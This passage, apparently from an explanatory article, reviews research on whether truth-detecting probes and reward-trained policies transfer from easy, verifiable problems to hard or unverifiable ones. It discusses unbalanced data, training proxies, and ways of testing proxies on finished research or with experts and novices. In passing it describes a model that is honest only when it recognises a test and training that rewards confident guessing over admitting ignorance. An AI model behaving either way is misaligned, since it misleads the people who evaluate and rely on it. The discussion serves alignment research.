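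### When the claims take more steps

The professor makes a problem misleading without making the mathematics harder. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) instead increased the number of steps needed to check a claim. Its arithmetic statements used one operation (37 + 15 = 52), two ((37 + 15) − 4 = 48) or three. Other statements gave the number of cities in a list that were in a certain country.

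They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on one-operation sums did well on new one-operation sums, much worse on sums with two operations, and worse still on sums with three.

For the cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, training on lists of two gave about 22% of the gain from training on lists of five. By contrast, the probe trained on one-operation sums averaged 0.96 on simple statements about where cities are. In these experiments, adding a few steps reduced transfer more than changing the subject completely.

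The model read each statement without writing out any working, which may explain much of this. If it doesn't finish a calculation while reading, its activations may not clearly encode whether the statement is correct. With one form of the prompt, even a probe trained directly on three-operation sums scored only 0.59. A model allowed to reason in writing might not have the same trouble.

### Unbalanced sets and questions without answers

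Methods that learn from unlabelled problems are usually given equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. A developer without the answers can't arrange this. Canavan and colleagues varied the proportion of correct solutions in GSM8K and found that two kinds of unlabelled probe did much worse when all the solutions were correct. When all the solutions were wrong, the probes did at least as well as with a balanced set.

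The probe trained on number comparisons has an advantage here because it never uses the unlabelled set. In another test, the detectors had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. This task is very different from the easy task of comparing numbers, but the number-trained probe transferred well with a 70-billion-parameter model. When at least 99% of the unlabelled examples were safe, it reached an AUROC of 0.87, and no other method passed 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67.

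For questions with no correct answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, for instance about the right to bear arms. A good detector would give clear verdicts on the mathematics and scores near the middle on the opinions. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ · Var(mathematics scores) / Var(all scores)

where both types of claim count equally in the total. If correct solutions score +1, incorrect ones −1 and every opinion 0, the result is 100%. If the scores for opinions are spread out in the same way as those for mathematics, it is 50%. Every method without labels on the hard claims stayed below 60%, including some that were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

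The scores went wrong in different ways. According to the blog summary *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), some detectors had learned to tell mathematics from politics. A method that repeatedly prompted the model with its own earlier verdicts ended up treating liberal answers to political questions as correct. A developer couldn't have told from that method's scores alone that those questions had no correct answer.

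### Two attempted remedies

One remedy is to train a probe on the labelled number comparisons and the unlabelled hard problems together. The hope is that the hard problems reveal which features matter for them and the easy labels rule out the irrelevant ones. The other remedy is to combine the scores of 128 or 256 probes, based on either how much they agree with one another or how well each does on the number comparisons.

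Ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations were the only methods that tracked factual accuracy more than political leaning on the PolitiFact statements. They were less successful on a set of news comments, where the prompt asked about sexual content and the competing feature was toxicity. No remedy worked reliably across all the tests. Agreement among probes is a poor safeguard when most of them pick up the same irrelevant feature, just as majority voting fails when most attempts share a mistake.

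The experiments were also slightly easier than the real case, because they included two steps that a developer without any answers to the hard problems could not take. Canavan and colleagues chose which layer of the model to read based on results on ordinary GSM8K, and they used true answers to decide which end of an unlabelled probe's scale meant "true".

### Detectors and trained policies

None of these experiments trained a policy. Canavan and colleagues left out methods that fine-tune the model, and they had the model give verdicts without reasoning first. The size of the drops therefore applies to detectors and simple prompting. A policy that works out Weng's pay step by step might ignore the professor. The results for unbalanced sets matter even less for RLVR on easy problems, because it doesn't learn from a pool of unlabelled solutions.

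The ambiguity in the easy labels does apply to a policy. If being correct and agreeing with experts earn the same rewards on every easy problem, the rewards can't determine which one the model will do when they conflict. Overconfidence is a plausible risk too. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of success earns 0.05 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. If a developer uses a detector to reward a policy, the policy is also trained on the detector's mistakes.

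A developer can look for some of these mistakes without knowing any answers. When a model has to choose between two solutions, exactly one of which is correct, and its choice changes when the professor changes sides, one of its two choices must be wrong. If this happens on 30% of the questions, the model's average error rate over the two versions is at least 15%. But passing this test doesn't confirm transfer, because a model whose choices never change may still be wrong every time.

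### Will broader training be enough?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much more optimistic about transfer. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he compares reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of text, mostly fan fiction as he remembers it, and didn't generalise well to other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, although that exact task wasn't in its training data.

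Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same course, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says "we already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He is "almost certain" that there is a reliable path to tasks that can't be verified, but his remaining doubt is about these tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

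Amodei cites no experiment in the interview to support his claim about transfer, but earlier results don't refute it. When Yin and colleagues trained an existing assistant model on mathematics, its conversation improved little. However, they trained one small model on one subject, and Amodei's argument depends on a wide range of tasks.

The comparison with pretraining is weakest on measurement. Every text has a real next word, so the developers of GPT-2 could test its predictions on any kind of writing, and Amodei recalls having many such measures. A research judgement that nobody can grade has no equivalent measure. Adding more tasks with rewards broadens the training, but the training still doesn't include the judgement itself.

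Bowkis and colleagues cite this interview when they argue that human feedback, or a model's criticism of its own work, explains models' good writing better than transfer does. Writing is their example more than Amodei's. He says models are good at writing comments, presumably in code, but he counts a novel among the tasks that are hard to verify. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't test it. Because readers can judge writing, a company could test it by training one copy of a model only on verifiable tasks and another with feedback on writing as well, then asking readers to compare the results.

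### Training on a substitute task

For work that people are bad at judging, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which the developer wants done, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A developer can check those predictions exactly by running the tests.

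There is good reason to expect some transfer, because both tasks involve predicting how models behave, and a model that predicts well may have learned what drives that behaviour. But Bowkis and colleagues say that the proxy is no better than the honesty tests behind it. Suppose the model under study is honest only when it recognises a test. A prediction that it will answer honestly in 98% of the tests may get a perfect score without showing how the model behaves elsewhere.

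The difficulty comes from a circle in the argument:

1. People make systematic mistakes when they grade the true task, so training on their grades would reward some wrong answers.
2. The developer trains on a proxy with reliable grades instead.
3. This works only if getting better at the proxy also makes the model better at the true task.
4. Confirming that requires reliable grades for the true task, which the developer didn't have in the first place.

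Bowkis and colleagues set out three conditions. Good performance on the proxy has to indicate good performance on the true task. That connection has to hold when the model moves from training to real use, where the problems may be different. The model also has to keep performing well after the move.

They worry less about the move to real use, partly because developers can continue training on data from deployment. This seems too optimistic about the connection between the proxy and the true task. Further training can restore accuracy on the proxy, which the developer can still grade. But if the proxy no longer indicates performance on the true task, its scores may stay high and the developer may not notice the problem, as happened with the training scores in Pang and Wang's experiment.

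In most sciences, evidence eventually corrects a bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Waiting for such evidence is riskier when the judgement is that a powerful AI system is safe to release. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from the same institute, suggests that safety research may have few tasks whose outcomes are safe to observe.

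Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict which proxies will work, or they could find better ways to grade the true task, for example by dividing it into smaller questions that people can judge. With better grading, the proxy would no longer be strictly necessary, but training on the proxy and using the better grading only to check the result might still take fewer resources.

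Dividing up the task still leaves some judgement, and the pieces of evidence may share a flaw. Suppose ten studies support a proxy and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption with a 20% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 20%. Studies of transfer could easily share such an assumption, such as that problems with hidden answers behave like problems with no available answers.

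### Testing proxies on finished research

One test that Bowkis and colleagues propose uses research that ended after the model's training data was collected. Developers would train copies of a model on different proxies, ask each copy about the finished projects and compare its answers with what the researchers found. A related test gives the model the notes and code from a partly completed project and compares how well the model and people continue the work.

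The supply of suitable projects is limited. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older models, because more research has finished since their training ended, but those models are also weaker. With 200 yes-or-no questions and an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a small advantage for one proxy could be due to chance.

Finished projects are also a biased sample, because they leave out questions that nobody managed to settle, which may be the ones where a developer most needs help. Some published conclusions are also wrong. A project's result may be clear while its meaning is disputed. For example, a model could correctly predict that a detector's score will fall to 0.57 and still misjudge what this implies about the next generation of AI systems.

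### Testing proxies with experts and novices

The other proposed test uses tasks that experts can judge and novices can't. Bowkis and colleagues propose it mainly for measuring how much oversight methods help novices, but it can also be used to test training proxies. A developer could train one copy of a model on a proxy that novices can check, and another on experts' grades for the task itself. Experts would then grade both copies and the original model. The original model's score would provide the floor that a test of transfer needs, and the score of the copy trained on experts' grades would provide the ceiling.

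This test can include many more examples than finished research can provide, and researchers can repeat it with new experts. It can also include tempting mistakes. For example, novices reviewing a medical study might be impressed by the number of patients and miss that the treated group was healthier to begin with. If the proxy-trained model makes the same mistake, the experts can catch it.

Pretraining leakage is a concern here too, since the proxy might succeed by getting the model to use expert knowledge it has already read. That would help less on questions the experts also get wrong. Like the withheld-answer experiments in mathematics, the test is therefore better at ruling out a proxy than at confirming one.

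Both tests would be more informative if they included cases that separate good judgement from agreement with experts, as the professor does in the experiments of Canavan and colleagues. Suppose that before 100 research projects finished, most experts expected the right result in 85 of them. A model that only predicts expert opinion would get 85 right, and so would a model that weighs the evidence and is right 85% of the time, whatever the experts think. On the 15 projects where most experts were wrong, the first model would get none right and the second would get about 13. To find such cases, researchers would need a record of what experts expected before each result came out.
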